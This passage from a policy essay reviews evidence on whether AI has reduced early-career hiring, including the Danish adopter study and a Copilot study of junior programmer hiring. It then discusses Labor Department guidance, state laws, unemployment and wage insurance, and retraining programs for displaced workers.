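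They found no unusual rise, either in the rate itself or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively looking for one. When they included these graduates, the rate was nearly two points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026.

This does not contradict the payroll study, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in certain occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates without work. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a restaurant job lowers employment in an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. The payroll figures are consistent with many graduates doing this, since total early-career employment fell by only about 2%. A graduate who returns to university instead also lowers employment in the exposed occupation, but Fairlie and Wu exclude students from their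 count.

Summer 2026 could also look normal because it is being compared with summers when hiring was already poor. The payroll gap had reached 15% by July 2025. A household survey can also miss a modest rise in such a small group. Fairlie and Wu's result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse, but it doesn't show whether graduates found jobs that used their degrees.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a different reason not to blame AI. Over the past three years, unemployment has risen among young workers without degrees as well as among young graduates, even though the graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak for all entry-level workers, though AI could still have made it worse for some of them.

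### Employers that adopted AI

Exposure measures only what AI could do, so a more direct test is to compare employers that adopted AI with employers that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark, where hiring and firing cost employers about as little as in the United States. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government employment records.

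Early-career employment had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, including software development and customer support, as it had in America. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall fall of about 0.6 points, which is less than a quarter. However, the records stop in December 2024, and the method would miss a fall in hiring at employers that had not adopted AI but expected to.

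Raymond and Dillon reached a different result in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026). They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub and could buy its AI coding assistant, Copilot, from January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Firms that adopt AI early tend to differ from other firms, which can make simple comparisons misleading. When the economists compared adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release, they found that adopters' technical hiring fell 10% relative to non-adopters', but their technical staff grew 7% on the same basis, so the comparison could support either side of the debate.

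They got around this by using the dates on which each firm's GitHub contract came up for review. The firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, and a review was the easiest time to buy it. A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Most firms would have made the same decision with or without a review, so the effect on firms that adopted because of one must be larger. The economists estimate that adopting Copilot reduced technical hiring at these firms by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55.

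Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at these firms. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, though the firms became choosier about their experience and degrees. Departures did not rise. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. Both results make ordinary budget cycles a less likely explanation for the drop in junior hiring.

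Copilot in this period mostly complemented programmers' work by suggesting code and answering questions as they worked. Employers still cut junior hiring, so the link in the payroll study between using AI to automate work and job losses probably does not always hold.

The Danish result and the Copilot result can both be true. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so their average could hide a sizable fall among junior programmers. They also studied general chatbots, while Raymond and Dillon studied a tool for one kind of work and had six more months of data. For junior programmers at large firms, the Copilot study is the best evidence so far that AI itself has reduced hiring. It is much less clear that AI has done so in other occupations. Even in technical work, Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in hiring after 2022 to the wider downturn,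 and some of the junior engineers whom large firms did not hire may have found work at smaller ones.

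## Protecting workers on the job and preparing for job losses

Whatever AI is doing to hiring, people who already have jobs are affected by how their employers use it. The federal government's main advice to employers is the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, which began with Executive Order 14110. The department published eight principles in May 2024 and added best practices that October. In brief, the principles are:

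- Workers and their representatives should have genuine input into AI systems at work. (The department calls this its "North Star".)
- Developers should build AI in ways that protect workers.
- Organizations should have clear rules, human oversight and regular evaluation for their AI.
- Employers should be open with workers and applicants about the AI they use.
- AI should not undermine the right to organize, or rights on safety, pay and discrimination.
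- AI should help people do their work and improve job quality.
- Employers should support and train workers when AI changes or eliminates their jobs.
- Employers should limit the data they collect on workers and handle it responsibly.

Few employers would object to any of this, because it is so general. The best practices are more demanding.

### One employer's scheduling software

Suppose a warehouse company with 500 workers wants AI to write the weekly schedule and issue a warning to anyone who works below a target speed. The department uses the term "significant employment decisions" for decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and other terms of employment. Scheduling and discipline both count, so most of the best practices apply.

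The company would ask workers about the plan before buying anything. They may know things the vendor doesn't, for example that some aisles hold heavy goods, so a single speed target would penalize whoever works there. If the workers have a union, the company should bargain with it in good faith over the AI and any electronic monitoring. But just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. Where there is no union, the employer chooses whom to consult and whether to listen.

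The company would then run a pilot, perhaps on one shift and with the warnings switched off. It would train the workers on that shift, collect their comments and fix what went wrong. Before extending the system to the other workers, it would tell them what the software is for, what data it collects, and how it will monitor them and influence decisions about them.

The company would also audit the system for discrimination before using it, and publish the results. Suppose the audit finds that the software would have issued warnings to 6% of workers without disabilities (27 of 450) and 18% of workers with disabilities (9 of 50), because it counts approved rest breaks as idle time. The company would then have to correct the software or find a different tool. It should also check that schedules are predictable and leave enough rest between shifts, and keep monitoring the results after launch.

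Once the system is running, a trained manager would review each warning, because the department advises against relying solely on AI for significant employment decisions. The department calls for "meaningful" oversight but does not define how much attention that takes. A manager who approves 60 warnings in an hour has one minute for each. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed code less thoroughly after AI increased the volume of code, and managers could easily come to review warnings less thoroughly too.

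A worker who gets a warning could ask for a plain explanation of the AI's part in it, see the data behind it, correct errors and appeal to a person. The department set no deadline for appeals and did not require the person hearing them to be independent of the manager who approved the warning. The company would collect only the data it needed for a defined purpose, keep its monitoring out of break rooms, and share nothing outside the business and its agents without the worker's consent, unless the law required it.

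### Advice that employers can ignore

The warehouse company has no legal obligation to follow these steps. The department stated that the document is non-binding and that an employer can commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. A company could announce that it supports worker empowerment and human oversight and still have no pilot, audit or appeal procedure. The advice on money is especially weak, since employers whose profits rise because of AI "can consider" sharing the gains.

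Some of the best practices restate existing law. Whether or not they use AI, employers must pay for all hours worked, accommodate disabilities and not interfere with union organizers. The practices that depend on an employer's goodwill are mostly new, such as worker input, pilots, independent audits and appeals.

Employers' lawyers had mixed views. In *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*, Wang, Kelley and Young complained that employers had no opportunity to give direct feedback and that the guidance did not reflect how organizations really use AI. The department wrote that it had received input from employers and others and had held public listening sessions. Both accounts may be true, since an employer can speak at a listening session without seeing a draft. The lawyers still recommended adopting the practical parts of the guidance, because binding laws might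 follow.

On the labor side, the Economic Policy Institute welcomed the principles as a roadmap but has more recently focused on workers' power. It contends that the best AI policy for workers would be to remove barriers to unions, improve social insurance and keep unemployment low (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). This is a fair criticism of voluntary principles, because a union could write notice and appeals into a contract and enforce them, as Hollywood's screenwriters did with protections against AI after their 2023 strike.

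In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the presidential order behind the document. The Department of Labor still has its October 2024 announcement online, under a general notice that some news releases may not reflect current policies. Employers should treat the best practices as a checklist from a previous administration. The revocation did not change their legal duties, because the document never created any.

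### What states require

Illinois has made some of these ideas law through an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Employers there may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or other terms of employment, and they must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The amendment would not require the warehouse company to consult workers, run a pilot, commission an audit or hear appeals.

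California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also apply discrimination law to automated decisions about workers. Employers must keep records of these decisions for four years. Whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in a discrimination case, which encourages audits without requiring them.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will go further by requiring larger businesses to notify workers before letting software make such decisions with little human involvement. For a suspension or dismissal, these businesses will generally also have to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. An employer can avoid these duties by having a manager properly review each decision, as the Labor Department wanted.

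States have also begun to restrict automation itself, mostly to protect the public. Brookings reports that in 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Such laws protect jobs in only a few occupations. Bills in several states are closer to the department's advice. They would make employers assess the effects of automation before changing core job functions.

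### Measuring job losses

The best practices offer little to people who lose their jobs. Under them, employers should retrain displaced workers and move them to other positions "whenever feasible", but the employer decides what is feasible. Otherwise, workers depend mainly on public programs, which governments can't plan well without knowing how many people need them.

The unemployment rate does not show why people are out of work. One solution is to make employers report the reason. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off, and how many positions they left unfilled, because of AI. The count of unfilled positions matters at least as much as the count of layoffs, because early-career employment has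 fallen mainly through reduced hiring. The proposal was still a bill when Brookings discussed it in June 2026.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are not very reliable. A company that hired too many people may blame AI to look modern to investors, while a company worried about bad publicity may blame the economy. Brookings notes that observers have interpreted this year's layoffs at tech companies both as an early sign of AI's effects and as "AI washing". A legal duty to report would not solve this, since even an honest manager may not know whether a job would have survived without AI.

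It would be better to link records of who uses AI to employment records, as Raymond and Dillon did for large software employers. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal statistical agencies to study AI's effects with data they already collect. It also called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to produce regular analyses and plan for different scenarios. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organization GovAI, suggests ways for the hub to collect data.

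The latest major proposal suggests that the hub has not met the need. In December 2026, a task force run by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, published its final report. *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, SCSP's page for the report, calls for a new data partnership with much the same purpose as the hub. The Labor Department would lead it and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would run it, combining data from companies, states and educational institutions into continuous indicators of AI adoption, hiring and wages.

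NVIDIA profits when more people use AI, so its sponsorship is a reason for some caution about the task force's other proposals, which include subsidized AI accounts for students and small businesses. Better data is a safer recommendation. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also recommends it, arguing that official statistics are too slow to track AI's effects. AI companies have much of the best information on how people use AI, but they also have a stake in what it shows. The think tank Equitable Growth asks for data that are impartial as well as timely, and the need for impartiality is a good reason for a public agency to do the analysis.

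### Replacing lost income

Unemployment insurance is the main program for people who lose a job through no fault of their own. It typically replaces about half of a worker's previous pay, up to a cap that each state sets, for up to 26 weeks in most states. If the cap is $600 a week, a warehouse worker who earned $900 a week would get $450, or half, while a programmer who earned $2,000 would get $600, or 30%. The program therefore replaces a smaller share of pay for well-paid office workers, many of whom are in occupations exposed to AI.

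Unemployment insurance also misses many people. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, reports that claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026 and points to restrictive eligibility rules, limited funding and difficult paperwork. New graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim. Equitable Growth also notes that Congress's 2025 budget law made deep cuts to food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

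The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* takes the opposite view, that governments should build on unemployment insurance instead of inventing something new, because it already exists in all 50 states and can respond to many kinds of shock. Another big advantage is that nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff. Fixing unemployment insurance seems the better place to start, though it won't be enough if whole occupations shrink for good.

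EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the SCSP–NVIDIA task force wants both changes to unemployment insurance and special assistance for workers displaced by AI. The closest precedent for the special assistance is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined income support with training, job-search help and relocation allowances. Congress let it close to new groups of workers in July 2022. Equitable Growth (2026) draws lessons from it about scale, speed, workers' choice of services and better data. A version for AI would have an extra difficulty, because there is no record of AI taking over someone's tasks equivalent to the customs records that show whether imports rose.

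Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. If a worker's pay falls from $1,600 a week to $1,200, insurance that covers half the loss would add $200 a week for a limited period. This gives the worker a reason to accept a job quickly instead of holding out for the old salary.

Trade Adjustment Assistance included a scheme like this for workers aged 50 and over. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run. The result is encouraging, but it comes from older workers who lost their jobs to trade. A scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI would also fail if there were few jobs for them to accept.

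*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) proposes federal wage insurance and a national minimum for unemployment benefits that would adjust automatically in a crisis. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, Anthropic also supports wage insurance, for scenarios in which unemployment rises less severely. Congress has not enacted a wage insurance program for AI.

The task force also favors automatic adjustment, with governments choosing measurable thresholds in advance and expanding support when the labor market crosses them. This would avoid a long argument during a crisis, but the choice of measure is critical. A threshold based on the national unemployment rate would not have registered the fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, which happened while overall employment was growing. A threshold based on young people's employment in those occupations might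 have triggered aid, even though economists still disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

### Retraining

Retraining is the most popular of these ideas and the most thoroughly tested. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* reports on a review in which David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an Anthropic economist, examined 56 randomized American studies. Being offered a place in a program raised employment by two to three percentage points on average.

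Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs, reports that annual earnings rose by about $800, while a typical program took six months and cost roughly $13,000 per participant. At that rate, the added earnings would take about 16 years to match the cost of the program, if the gain lasted that long. The review concludes that such effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

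Some sectoral training programs do far better. They prepare people for jobs in a particular local industry, and employers help decide what to teach. A few raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But they screened applicants intensively, attempts to copy them have often failed, and building relationships with employers can take years. Most of the people studied were young or had low incomes. An accountant who loses a job mid-career may need years of study to regain the old salary, and these programs do not offer that.

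Getting hired after training seems to matter a great deal. Reisinger (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used tax records covering American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without training. The largest earnings gains came from programs that placed more people in jobs in the industry they had trained for, and the gains lasted even after people left those first jobs. This is encouraging for programs with strong links to employers, but worrying if AI reduces entry-level positions, because placement would then get harder just as more people need it.

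The main federal training law is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), and the evidence on it is mixed. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) uses more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. It finds that people rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Apprenticeships and partnerships with private employers had the best results. The study measured exposure by how routine the work was, which suits earlier computerization better than AI. Very few people in the sample received formal retraining, so the study is better evidence about WIOA as a whole than about training itself.

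*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* reports more hopeful results. It compares people who received WIOA-funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with their job search. The earnings gains were consistently high for workers from occupations with low AI exposure, and they rose sharply over the period for workers from highly exposed occupations. However, people were not randomly assigned to training, and those who sign up for months of it may be more determined than those who don't, even if the two groups look alike in the records.

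Federal policy relies heavily on retraining. In the AI Action Plan, the administration told the Labor Department to use existing discretionary money, where appropriate, to rapidly retrain workers displaced by AI, and to clarify how states could train workers at risk before they lose their jobs. The plan did not create an entitlement to training, and it could not create new funding without Congress. Legislators in New Jersey have introduced bills for a "right to retraining".

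### Acting before losses are certain

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will displace workers, but that this is no excuse for failing to pass policies that could help them today. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (May 2026) made the same point, arguing that the country does not have "the luxury of waiting for certainty". Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues for targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, because AI's effects will be uneven.

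These positions are partly compatible, since one is about when to act and the other about how broadly. They conflict when targeting depends on information nobody has yet. A program for people displaced by AI needs a way to identify them, and waiting for one would delay help. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it covers people whether or not AI caused their job loss, and improving it would help in any recession. Sectoral training also needs to start early, because good programs take years to build. Large AI-specific payments are easier to postpone, provided governments agree beforehand on the thresholds for starting them.

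Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, makes a similar argument about young people in a paper that Work Shift describes. If the shock is small, she writes, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". She also asks what is preventing employers from hiring. If beginners lack skills, training could help. If they cost too much for what they produce at first, a subsidy might work better. If there are too few jobs, neither more training nor better job matching will be enough.

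Lipson considers apprenticeships one of the safer choices. France more than doubled participation, to a million, in five years with the help of a large subsidy. Governments can end up paying for training that employers would have provided anyway, but apprenticeships reach people who have not yet been hired, whom unemployment and wage insurance do not cover. The SCSP–NVIDIA task force proposes paid entry-level residencies for the same group and more programs that let people earn while they learn. EconoTimes reports that the task force has no confirmed government funding for its recommendations and did not specify an amount for the "AI Prosperity Fund" that would help pay for worker support.
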